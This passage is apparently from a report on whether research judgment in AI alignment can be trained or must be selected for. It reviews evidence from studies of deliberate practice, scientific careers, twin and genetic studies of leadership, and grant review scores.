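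Choosing agendas doesn't count as deliberate practice under Ericsson's strict definition, because the feedback is never immediate. Predicting a mentor's answers comes closer, since the mentor responds at once to the learner's own problem. But the mentor can only give an opinion about whether an agenda is wrong, unlike a violin teacher, who can hear a wrong note.

These percentages describe differences between people, not how much training improves any one person, which is what a funder wants to know. Hambrick and colleagues cite a student who went from remembering 7 random digits to remembering 79 after more than 200 hours of training. If everyone in a group had trained for the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, however much they had all improved. The percentages can also be too high, because people who are good at something tend to keep practising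 it.

A study of chess players in Buenos Aires may be more useful to someone choosing between training and selection. Players reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to reach master level. At 1,000 hours a year, that is three years for the fastest player and almost 24 for the slowest. Nanda could be right that research taste is learned, but if people differ this much in how fast they learn it, a funder would still gain a lot from finding the fast learners.

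### Yudkowsky's case against training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI alignment, strongly disputes that anyone knows how to teach research taste. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Near the end, he explains why he doesn't expect more money to produce the researchers the problem needs, who would have to notice fatal difficulties in a plan without anyone else pointing them out. He writes that he can do this, but that he doesn't understand how he does it or know how to train others to do it.

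Yudkowsky also doubts that funders can buy it, even by offering brilliant people from other fields $5 million each. Such people have impressive records because their fields quickly show which results are good. They might do much worse without that feedback, and they may have picked those fields because talent is easy to see there. He expects that neither they nor the funders could tell good alignment work from bad.

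He concedes that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, have better odds than someone picked at random. But he thinks reading is not enough, because the field needs people who could have written his list unprompted, and a reader who agrees with every item has only followed an argument.

Some of this fits with what Kahneman and Klein report. Their point about uneven expertise supports Yudkowsky's doubts about stars from fields with fast feedback. They also report that recognising a good idea is easier than finding one. Other grandmasters could see that a move by Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov was right when someone led them through it, but could not find it themselves. Similarly, few people can think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it.

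This gap is a problem for Nanda's method, because predicting a mentor's answers and guessing a paper's results mainly train recognition. Olah's first exercise makes learners produce ideas, but the mentor's ratings may teach them more about which ideas to drop than about how to think of better ones.

Yudkowsky's argument, however, gives little support to the view that the ability can only be selected for. He says he doesn't know how to train it, which leaves open that someone else could, and he thinks funders can't identify the right people in advance. He would put more hope, though not much, in separating large, credibly promised rewards for good work already done from advance funding for people who might do good work later. Such rewards would spare funders from predicting who will succeed, but funders would still have to recognise good work, which Yudkowsky doubts they can do.

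As evidence, Yudkowsky cites his failure to find or train a successor despite trying very hard, and says that nobody else had written such a list. Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that relatively few people work effectively on the problems most relevant to existential risk, but does not accept that the lack of other lists shows that other researchers could not have written one. He thinks the list is mainly rhetoric or teaching, which they had no special reason to prioritise. He adds that a report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, describes at least ten difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's twenty or so technical ones, and that only about half of those ten are also on Yudkowsky's list.

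Yudkowsky later invited others to write a comparable list on a narrower topic, with about a day's notice. He said he didn't really believe in such tests, because he could fail many that other people built around things they found easy. The same reasoning weakens what he inferred from nobody else having written the first list.

Both sides rely on their own experience of teaching. Nanda's MATS mentees had already passed a competitive selection, so their progress may be due as much to who they were as to his method. Olah thinks the exercises helped him and the occasional person he mentored, but says he is hardly an expert. Yudkowsky does not say whom he tried to train or how, so his failure could be due to the students, the teaching or the difficulty of the subject. Neither side compares people who received the training with similar people who did not. Studies of eminent scientists' students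 cover many more people, but the same selection effect complicates their results.

A programme could test the central part of Nanda's method fairly cheaply. For three months, a randomly chosen half of its fellows would write down predictions of their mentors' answers, while the others asked for advice as usual. Both groups would then judge proposals for projects whose results the organisers already knew. The design is practical, since researchers have run randomized trials of judgment training with forecasters and company founders. The trial would show whether the habit makes people better at recognising good projects, but finding out whether they also create better agendas would take many years.

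## The stable individual factor in scientific careers

If research judgment grows with practice, scientists should on average write better papers late in their careers than early on. Publication records can be used to test this for thousands of people without a training programme. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) ran this test in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* and found no improvement. Their study is the strongest argument from career data that the ability to do important research is a fixed trait.

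### When the best paper comes

They started with 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Their main results come from 2,887 of these physicists, who published for at least 20 years, wrote at least ten papers and never went more than about five years without publishing. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years, which reflect what a field takes up as well as the paper's quality.

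Most of these physicists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first. This timing followed how many papers they published at each stage, so it isn't evidence that scientists lose their creativity with age. Sinatra and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the citation counts among each person's papers while keeping the publication dates the same. The most-cited papers in the shuffled careers came at the same times as those in the real ones.

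Each scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of their publications, from first to last. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule, and they also found it in six other fields, from biology to economics. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Under this rule, a scientist who writes 50 papers has a 20% chance that the most-cited one is among the last ten, and the same chance that it is among the first ten. If experience steadily made scientists better at choosing problems, the last ten should be more likely to include it.

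### Separating the person from luck

Random timing doesn't mean that all scientists are equally good. Some physicists' papers did well again and again, which would be very unlikely if every paper's success were pure luck. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed a model with two factors:

c = Q × p

Here c is a paper's citations after ten years. Q is specific to the scientist and stays the same for life. The other factor, p, is luck, interpreted as the potential of the project. Each paper gets a new random value of p, drawn from the same distribution for everyone.

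Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over many papers the luck averages out. That leaves a simple estimate:

Q = e^(average of ln c − 0.92)

The 0.92 is the average of ln p among the physicists. The table shows the arithmetic for two invented scientists with four papers each, which would be far too few for a reliable estimate.

| Scientist | Citations of each paper | Total | Average of ln c | Q |
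|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 10, 20, 40 | 75 | 2.65 | 5.6 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 500 | 507 | 2.07 | 3.2 |

B has almost seven times as many citations but a lower Q, because the logarithm reduces the effect of B's one big success. A high Q therefore requires many good papers.

For a single paper, luck matters more than Q. Sinatra and colleagues estimate that a physicist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times the typical number of citations, while a paper one standard deviation above average in luck gets about 2.6 times. On these estimates, Q accounts for about 18% of the variation in log citations between papers. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the model to 1.2 million scientists in 14 fields and attributed a much larger share to the person, ranging from about 45% to 48% across fields. Range restriction may partly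 explain the difference, since the 2,887 physicists had all lasted 20 years and people with a low Q may have left earlier.

### How constant Q is

Sinatra and colleagues used two tests of whether Q stays constant over a career. They first estimated it over a moving window of 30 papers. For about 75% of scientists, the estimate varied no more than it would by luck if the true Q were constant, and for the rest it varied slightly more. They then compared the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers. For 95.1%, the difference was within the range found in shuffled careers.

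These tests rule out general improvement better than individual improvement. The random-impact rule shows that scientists don't improve on average, since otherwise their best papers would tend to come late, but some could be improving while others decline. Someone with 50 papers has only 25 in each half, so luck alone could easily make the two estimates of Q differ by a factor of 1.7. A scientist whose true Q rose by half would therefore usually appear constant.

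The results also describe ordinary careers, where feedback on the choice of problems is very slow. Kahneman and Klein would expect little improvement under those conditions even if judgment were trainable. A constant Q is therefore evidence against relying on experience alone to produce good research leads, but weaker evidence against mentoring or courses that give better feedback.

Even if Q is constant, a funder may learn it too late to use it. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from each scientist's first 20 papers and used it to predict the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. By the fortieth paper, 71% of scientists were within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with the 95% or so expected if the model's uncertainty estimates had been accurate. Most fellowship applicants also have far fewer than 20 papers. *Predictability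 of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of forecasting research, concludes that predictions of future impact from the h-index are almost worthless for early-career scientists.

### What Q might contain

Albert-László Barabási, senior author on the Q-model paper, thought Q combined ability and education, and that scientists have it from the start of their careers. He does not claim that it is inborn. Quartz's *A new equation suggests scientists are about as good at the start* quotes him telling *Nature*, "I hate to call it innate".

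That leaves a large role for training before the first paper. In career data, a lasting advantage from a good doctoral supervisor would look the same as inborn talent. But if supervisors are the cause, a funder could get more good scientists by paying for more good supervision.

Q may also include taste in problems, even though Sinatra and colleagues assume that everyone draws projects from the same distribution, which would mean that nobody is better than anyone else at choosing them. Citations reveal only the product of Q and p, so if one physicist always chose problems with twice the potential, the formula would give that physicist twice the Q. A high Q could therefore come from choosing problems well, carrying out the work well, or writing clear papers, and the career data can't separate these.

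Q could also come from a scientist's position. A famous university, a large laboratory, a fast-growing subfield and well-known coauthors can all raise citations for decades. Sinatra and colleagues checked part of this by dividing credit among coauthors and leaving out individual collaborators, and Q changed little. So no single collaborator explains a high Q, but a network of good collaborators might. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how Q depends on education, institution or subfield, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q measured these instead of ability.

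Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, went further and produced a similar pattern in a simulation that leaves out talent. In it, 1,000 scientists publish 25 papers each. The first citations go to papers at random. After that, scientists mostly copy citations from earlier papers, and they are more likely to copy a citation if the cited author already has many. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If every paper had an equal chance of making the top 25, this would happen in about 0.2% of runs.

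Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated one of the curves they used to reject pure luck. The Q-model still fits better after the correction, but by much less. He also points out that only 22 of 60 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, appear on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. A Q based on citations would therefore miss a good deal of mathematical talent.

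Simkin's simulation, however, can't show whether a person's success stays constant over 30 years, because all the scientists publish all their papers at the same moment. If reputation were the main cause of citations, later papers should do better as an author's reputation grew, and the random-impact rule counts against that. Simkin also notes that winners of the Abel Prize, another top award in mathematics, are far more likely than other mathematicians to be on the list, so citations cannot be entirely random.

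More recent work on software tries to separate a lasting personal factor from success that feeds on itself for a while. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied people who publish software packages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and counted how many other packages came to depend on each one's work. They measured how strongly the success of one work correlated with that of another k works later, and fitted this formula:

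r(k) = A + B × ρ^k

The constant A represents lasting differences between people, since it contributes to the correlation between even distant works. The second term represents momentum, which fades as works get further apart because ρ is less than one. In the main analysis, A was about 0.25, and lasting differences accounted for only about a fifth of the total correlation between neighbouring works.

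The estimate of one fifth is very uncertain. The data had a gap of more than two years, which Ibrahim and Zaki filled by interpolation. When they left out the affected measurements, the lasting factor's share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other. They are more confident that some lasting factor exists. Like Sinatra and colleagues, they found that the timing of a person's biggest success was close to random. They decline to call the factor "ability" because it also includes visibility and position on the platform.

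### Hot streaks

A constant Q also fails to explain why successes come close together. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with the Q-model paper, examined the careers of 20,040 scientists. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. This clustering should not happen if Q is constant and luck is drawn afresh for each paper.

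Liu and colleagues fitted a model in which people have a normal level of performance, rise to a higher level for a time, and then fall back. About 90% of the scientists had at least one of these hot streaks, and most of those had only one. A streak typically lasted four or five years. Scientists did not publish more papers during a streak, but their papers were cited more. Streaks began at random points in a scientist's sequence of papers, which explains how the single best paper can fall at a random point even though the best papers cluster together.

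This evidence complicates the trait view without overturning it. Scientists who normally did better also did better in their streaks, so lasting differences between people remain. But the same person can perform well above their usual level for years. The cause is unknown. Four or five years is about as long as a group might spend on a research agenda, so a streak may come from finding a good agenda, perhaps by luck, rather than from a temporary improvement in judgment.

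Streaks also make it harder to interpret persistence over short periods. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) studied researchers who, in a single year, wrote the equivalent of more than four papers in the top 10% of their field by citations. The typical researcher in this group also wrote top-10% papers up to three years before and after that year. A high Q would produce that result, but a hot streak could produce much of it too. A funder who backs these researchers may therefore choose some of them just as their streak ends.

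If scientists could learn to start a hot streak, part of research leadership would be trainable. A follow-up study, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021), examined what people do before a streak. It sorted each scientist's papers by topic and measured how widely their work ranged across topics. Scientists tended to try an unusual variety of topics before a streak and then concentrate on one. A streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin when they did both in that order. It was less likely than the baseline when they explored without then focusing, or focused without having explored.

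The pattern held when the researchers compared people with their own usual habits, so it can't be explained only by better scientists exploring more. The topic scientists settled on was also less likely to be the latest, most cited or most popular of those they had tried, which suggests they chose with some care. A programme could teach this sequence by having fellows try several problems before committing to one. But the evidence is correlational, and success may cause the focus. Anyone who stumbles on a promising result will probably keep working on it, while those who find nothing will keep exploring or give up. Telling people to concentrate on one topic would not give them a promising one.

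### What happens after a failure

*Early-career setback and future career impact*, a study of near misses for NIH grants, comes closer to showing that a person's performance can change, because it compares people whom a review score separated almost by chance. It covers R01 grant applications from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. Of these scientists, 561 scored just well enough for funding and 623 just missed. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten characteristics, including earlier publications and citations.

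The near misses who stayed in the NIH system later wrote better-cited papers than the narrow winners, even though the winners' grants averaged $1.3 million. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were in the top 5% of their field and year by citations, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The gap was similar in the following five years, and the two groups published about the same number of papers per person.

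Selection could explain the near misses' advantage if those who gave up were the weaker scientists. A single near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. To test this explanation, the researchers removed winners until the same share of each group remained, choosing those with many papers but few hits because removing them would most help the winners' average. The remaining near misses still did better than the remaining winners.

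That is a demanding test, since real departures would be unlikely to remove the weakest people so precisely. It assumes that the winners who left would also have left if they had missed the grant. If winning and missing drove out different kinds of people, the groups could differ by more than the gap in departures suggests. To check whether winning had made the winners worse, the researchers also compared the near misses with applicants who had scored well above the threshold and had better records beforehand. Ten years later, the near misses had caught up with these applicants.

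So a single event after doctoral training probably changed how well these scientists' papers did. This is hard to reconcile with a Q that nothing can alter once a career begins, although the study doesn't show that judgment improved. The researchers tested whether the near misses had turned to more novel work, found better collaborators, changed direction or moved institution, but none of these explained the gap. The only hint of a change was that they published somewhat more in fashionable areas, which didn't explain the gap either. They may have worked harder or chosen projects more carefully.

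Funders also would not get more good research by rejecting people. The near misses who stayed produced hits at a rate 21% higher than the winners, but fewer of the near misses stayed. If those who left produced no further hits, the near misses as a whole produced roughly as many hits as the winners.

*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined why some people improve after repeated failures and others don't. Its data included 776,721 R01 applications by 139,091 investigators between 1985 and 2015. The study compared investigators who eventually won a grant after a run of rejections with those who never won and had stopped applying for at least five years. The two groups had made similar numbers of attempts, and their first applications had received similar scores.

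Those who went on to win then improved their scores and took less and less time between attempts, while the others did neither. The difference in timing was visible by the second failure. The improvement in score between the first and second applications was small enough that it could be chance, but it was much clearer over the whole run of failures, even without the final, successful attempt.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which an application has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data. For each part, the applicant either reuses the best version from the last few attempts or writes a new one. People who draw on enough past attempts keep what worked and improve steadily. Those who draw on too few keep replacing good parts and stop improving, even though they do at least as much work. Near the threshold between the two groups, a small difference in how many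 past attempts people draw on leads to very different results.

Two applicants with the same first score may therefore have very different prospects, and a panel that sees only the first application can't tell them apart. The difference might be a habit that a mentor could teach, such as keeping the sections that reviewers liked. It might instead be a stable ability to learn from criticism, which shows only after people have received some. Yin and colleagues observed who improved but did not try to teach anyone, so their data fit both explanations. People who learn well from reviewers' quick feedback may also learn much less from a research agenda that takes years to fail.

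## Twin and personality studies of who becomes a leader

Career records can't show whether a scientist's lasting advantage, such as the Q that Sinatra and colleagues estimated, is inborn or comes from early training. Twin studies can roughly separate the two. Nobody seems to have run one on research leads, but several teams have studied why some twins become managers or supervisors.

### How the twin method works

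Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason. Geneticists use this comparison to estimate the trait's heritability, the share of the differences between people in a given population that is statistically due to genetic differences.

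Suppose researchers give everyone a leadership score and work out how strongly twins' scores correlate. Call heritability h², and let c² be the share of the differences due to the environment that twins have in common, such as their parents' income. Then:

r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of h², so:

h² = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]

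For example, if the correlation were 0.40 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, h² would be 0.30 and c² would be 0.10. The remaining 0.60 would cover everything that makes identical twins differ. That includes jobs and mentors that only one twin had, but also luck and measurement error, so it isn't the share that training could change.

The method assumes identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins, at least in ways that affect the outcome. If teachers treat identical twins more alike, and this makes their careers more alike, the formula overstates heritability. Conley, Rauscher and colleagues (2013) tested the assumption in *Heritability and the Equal Environments Assumption*, using twins who were wrong about which kind they were or whom survey staff had misclassified. Identical twins raised as fraternal twins, for instance, share all their genes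 but should get the same treatment as fraternal twins. The results largely supported the assumption for a range of outcomes. It could still fail for leadership if employers respond to height or looks, though many geneticists would count that as an indirect effect of genes.

### Twins who became managers

Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues (2006), in *The determinants of leadership role occupancy*, surveyed male twins born in Minnesota, with an average age of about 37. The men listed the supervisory posts they had held, from work group leader to company president, and the professional associations in which they had played a leading role. The researchers combined these into one score, compared 119 identical with 94 fraternal pairs, and estimated the score's heritability at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 44%.

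That interval would be much wider if Arvey and colleagues had kept the twins' shared environment in their model, but they left it out because they found no sign that it mattered. With so few pairs, the simple formula above would have a margin of error of nearly 50 percentage points either way. Errors in the score also make heritability look lower than it is. They put the score's reliability at 0.55 or more. If it was only 0.55, a perfect measure of the same thing would be about 55% heritable (0.30 / 0.55).

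In 2007, Arvey, Zhang and colleagues repeated the study with 107 identical and 89 fraternal pairs of women (*Developmental and Genetic Determinants of Leadership Role Occupancy Among Women*). They estimated the heritability of holding leadership roles at 32%. They also asked the women which events or people had moved them into leadership. Work and educational experiences, such as training, demanding jobs and mentors, explained about 12% of the differences in leadership independently of genes. Family experiences explained nothing more once the model accounted for genes.

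The 12% is the closest these studies come to showing a training effect, but it could also reflect selection. Employers choose whom to train, and women who rose to senior posts had more reason to remember a course or a mentor as a turning point. The 2006 paper suggests a better design, in which only one twin in each pair takes a leadership course. If a coin toss decided which twin took it, neither genes nor upbringing could explain an average difference afterwards between the trained and untrained twins.

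Other twin studies also find that genes matter, though the estimates vary. Chaturvedi, Zyphur and colleagues, in *The heritability of emergent leadership*, found a significant genetic contribution to emergent leadership among 12,112 Swedish twins. The review *A sociogenomic perspective on neuroscience in organizational behavior* puts heritability at about 30% to 60%, depending on how researchers define leadership. The higher figures come from questionnaires in which people describe their own leadership style.

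Few of the people in the Minnesota studies could have been research leads. Only 2.8% of the men who answered the leadership survey had a doctorate or a professional degree in law or medicine, as did about 1% of the women in the later study. A shift supervisor manages people, as the head of a laboratory does, but seldom decides what the group should work on for the next four years.

### The search for leadership genes

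Twin studies can't identify the genes involved. In *Born to lead?* (2013), De Neve, Mikhaylov and colleagues estimated that holding a leadership role was 24% heritable among young Americans, then looked for a gene that might contribute. Their 2010 working paper lists seven genes that affect signalling between nerve cells. One marker, rs4950, was associated with supervising other people, and they found the same association in a second sample.

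This was a candidate-gene study, meaning that the researchers chose likely genes in advance. Such studies of behaviour have a poor record. Their samples were usually small, and testing several genes raises the chance of a false positive. Genome-wide studies, which test millions of markers in much larger samples, later showed how small the real effects tend to be. The review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that the first large study of education covered about 125,000 people and found three variants that together explained about 0.02% of the differences in education between those people.

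SNPedia's wiki entry *Most common genotype in several populations; yet also higher leadership occupancy?* reports that one version of the genetic marker rs4950 raised the odds of holding a leadership position by about 50%, but that the wiki's editors know of no later replication.

A much larger study should have easily detected an effect of that size. Song, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being*, used job titles to classify 17% of 248,640 British people as leaders. They found one genetic region associated with holding a leadership position and eight associated with how much managing a person's job requires. None of the nine is on chromosome 8, where rs4950 lies.

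Common genetic variants accounted for only 3% to 9% of the differences in who held a leadership position, far less than the 30% estimated from twin studies. Song and colleagues attribute part of the gap to rare variants and to genes that act in combination, both of which their method misses. The twin estimates may also be too high.

Song and colleagues also combined each person's variants into a single score, which explained 0.04% of the differences in a separate sample. People in the top fifth of scores had 1.22 times the bottom fifth's odds of holding a leadership position. If 16 in every 100 people in the bottom fifth were leaders, about 19 in every 100 in the top fifth would be.

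More recent genome-wide studies have looked at occupations generally. Voloudakis, Therrien and colleagues (2025), in *Neuropsychiatric polygenic scores are weak predictors of professional categories*, used data from 421,889 people to test whether genetic scores for 17 traits related to the brain and mental health could predict which of 22 kinds of profession a person worked in. Even in the strongest association, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with only about 10% higher odds of working in that kind of profession.

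*Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* used data from 273,157 people and found that genetic scores explained up to about 10% of the differences in occupational status. Within families, the scores lost more than half their predictive power, partly because parents who pass on helpful genes often also provide a helpful home. A funder could therefore learn almost nothing from a candidate's DNA, and some of that information would be about the candidate's parents.

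### Whether upbringing changes the genetic share

Genes may matter more in some homes than in others. In *Beyond genetic explanations for leadership*, Zhang, Ilies and Arvey (2009) examined this among the Minnesota men, using their family's social status when they were teenagers, the support they remembered from their parents, and the conflict they remembered from those years. In their model, the estimated heritability of leadership was 76% among men whose family status was one standard deviation below average and 1% among those one standard deviation above. They suggest that people from harder backgrounds have to rely more on inherited strengths.

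The contrast is much weaker in the raw data. Zhang and colleagues also report the twin correlations for men above and below the average on each measure. The middle column of the table shows the results of applying the simple formula to these correlations.

| Upbringing | Heritability from the simple formula | Heritability from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower family status | 28% | 76% |
| Higher family status | 22% | 1% |
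| Less parental support | 36% | 76% |
| More parental support | 20% | 1% |
| More conflict with parents | 90% | 61% |
| Less conflict with parents | −4% | 7% |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because the model's figures are for men further from the average. Even so, the simple formula gives almost the same heritability at both levels of family status. For conflict, it gives one negative figure, which is impossible, and one of 90%, which is too high because the identical twins in that group correlated at only 0.51. Each group had between 25 and 57 pairs of each kind of twin, too few for a reliable estimate. The study is better evidence that the genetic share could vary with upbringing than of how much it varies.

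Even if the model is right, Zhang and colleagues did not find that better homes produce more leaders. None of the three measures correlated significantly with how much leadership the men had held. The study does show a way to test whether judgment depends on a trait that shows only with training. If it does, genes should explain more of the differences in judgment among people who had a good apprenticeship than among people who did not. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for homes, with genes explaining less of the differences in leadership among men from better ones.

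### Why heritability puts no limit on training

Heritability describes differences within one population under its present conditions, and it is a poor guide to what would happen if those conditions changed. For example, in well-fed populations, genetic differences account for about 80% of the variation in adult height. Yet *A century of trends in adult human height* (NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, 2016) estimates that South Korean women born in 1996 grew about 20 centimetres taller than those born in 1896. Genes can't have changed that much in a century, so the likely causes are better nutrition and health.

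Similarly, a course that improved everyone's research judgment by the same amount would leave the differences between people, and therefore heritability, unchanged. If everyone got an equally good apprenticeship, heritability might even rise, because people's experience would differ less.

Low heritability would not show that training works, either. Arvey and colleagues write that the large share not explained by genes suggests that people can develop as leaders. But that share includes measurement error and lucky promotions that no programme could reproduce. Heritability is more useful for predicting whether people would still differ after the same training. If it is well above zero, they probably would. A funder with an excellent course would then still gain from choosing carefully who takes it.

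### Personality, intelligence and leading well

Some of the genetic influence on leadership is shared with personality. The Minnesota men took a personality test six years before they answered the leadership survey. Those who liked to take charge and influence others later held somewhat more leadership positions, and so did those who worked hard and liked demanding projects. About a quarter of the genetic influence on leadership was shared with taking charge, and about two fifths with striving for achievement (these shares may overlap). So these studies may partly be measuring a wish to lead.

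The wish to lead can get people into leadership roles without making them good at the job. *Personality and Leadership* (Judge, Bono and colleagues, 2002) pooled 222 correlations from 73 samples. It separated leadership emergence (who becomes a leader or looks like one to others) from effectiveness (how well leaders perform). The table gives the correlations of each with five broad personality traits, corrected for measurement error.

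| Trait | Emergence | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Openness to experience | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| All five together | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Squaring the bottom row shows that personality explained about 28% of the differences in emergence but only 15% in effectiveness. Agreeable people were hardly more likely to become leaders, though they did better once in the role. But the measures of effectiveness were mostly ratings by superiors or subordinates, who may simply have liked working with agreeable people.

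Intelligence only modestly predicts leadership. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 after corrections, which explains about 7% of the variation in leadership. The correlation was stronger when intelligence was rated by other people than when it was measured by a test, so appearing intelligent may do more to help people become leaders than actual intelligence does.

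Test scores would probably predict even less among researchers, because almost everyone with a doctorate has already passed several selections for ability, which is another case of range restriction. Intelligence could be essential for research leadership even if test scores were little help in choosing between two good postdoctoral researchers.

### Scientists

Creative scientists share some, but not all, of the traits of people who become managers. Gregory Feist's *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (1998) found that more creative scientists were more confident, dominant, ambitious, flexible and open to new experience than less creative ones. Creative people in general, including artists, also tended to be more introverted, hostile and doubtful of accepted norms.

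This fits what yams and colleagues heard in AI safety, where people with vision and taste often seemed less willing to compromise. A panel that chose research leads for being sociable and agreeable might therefore reject some of the most original candidates. But the correlations don't show that hostility helps anyone think. Confidence could also result from success, though Feist found that these traits are fairly stable over time, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

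Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studies genius, asked in *Scientific Talent, Training, and Performance* (2008) how much of scientific achievement could be genetic. His method does not need twins who are both scientists. It starts with traits that predict achievement, and combines how well they predict it with how heritable they are. In its simplest form:

genetic share of achievement = r² × h²

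Here r is the correlation between the traits and achievement, and h² is the heritability of the traits. For example, if the traits correlate at 0.5 with achievement and are 50% heritable, the genetic share is 0.5² × 0.5, or 12.5%. Simonton's estimates were also modest. According to Arvey and colleagues, another team used similar reasoning and estimated that genes, acting through personality and intelligence, have an influence of almost 20% on who becomes a leader.

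Such estimates of the genetic share can be too low because they leave out useful traits that nobody has measured. The calculation also treats the inherited and learned parts of a trait as equally good predictors of achievement, so the estimate is too high if most of the benefit comes from the learned part.

Simonton had earlier proposed in *Talent and Its Development* (1999) that the components of a talent may multiply rather than add. Someone without one essential component would then have almost no talent for the field, however strong the others were. Identical twins would share the whole combination, but fraternal twins and other siblings rarely would. Talent could then be strongly genetic without running in families, which would fit the view that great research leads are rare and hard to produce. Testing this would require many pairs of twins who both had the chance to become scientists,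 and such pairs are hard to find.

*Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) provides the best evidence on which young scientists become leaders. The study used a 1992 survey of 714 first- and second-year graduate students at leading American departments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It checked 25 years later which of them had become STEM leaders, such as full professors at research-intensive universities, chief executives or senior figures in government.

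The future leaders already differed from the others in interests, values and personality at the start of graduate school. They were more focused on their careers and preferred to work longer hours, and later did so. These differences came before most of the students' research training, as the trait view predicts. However, most of the differences were small to medium, which by the usual convention means 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen future leader would score higher on such a trait than a randomly chosen non-leader only about 56% to 64% of the time.

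The students may also have learned these interests and values from parents, teachers or earlier research projects, so the differences need not be innate. Because they all attended top departments, the comparison can't show what those departments contributed. The students also had different supervisors, and good ones could have brought out their students' ambitions.

None of these studies measured whether a leader chose good problems. The Minnesota studies gave points for job titles. Song and colleagues used official occupation codes to count people in managerial jobs as leaders, so they probably classed most professors who run laboratories as non-leaders. McCabe and colleagues came closest, because universities promote scientists to full professor partly for their research, but grants, teaching and persistence also count towards promotion. Judging leadership by that promotion would include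 a professor who spends 20 years on an unimportant problem but exclude a junior researcher who opens up a new field and then leaves academia.

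## How well panels, admissions and promotions pick future leaders

A funder who thinks research judgment can't be taught still has to recognise it in candidates. Personnel psychologists measure this skill with predictive validity, the correlation between a score at selection and later performance. A panel with a validity of 1 would rank candidates perfectly, and one with a validity of 0 would do no better than a lottery. Validity is hard to estimate for research leads because the people a panel rejects often never get the money or the job they would need to show what they could do.

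### What grant review scores predict

NIH panels give most applications for an R01 grant a percentile score, where 0 is the best, and the NIH mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) examined 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better, and counted the citations to the papers each grant supported. The score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

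Fang and colleagues were responding to an earlier analysis of the same records, which was much more favourable to the panels. It covered 137,215 R01 grants from 1980 to 2008, including those with scores worse than 20. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) went with about 15% fewer citations to the grant's papers and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. The analysis compared grants from the same panel and year and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and university, so the reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

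The two results are compatible. Grants in the full data averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before any adjustment, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19% fewer citations, or about 54, which is less than a tenth of the standard deviation in citations. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.1, so scores explain about 1% of the variation in citations, the same share that Fang and colleagues found. Scores help predict average citations for a large group of grants but hardly help predict citations for a single grant.

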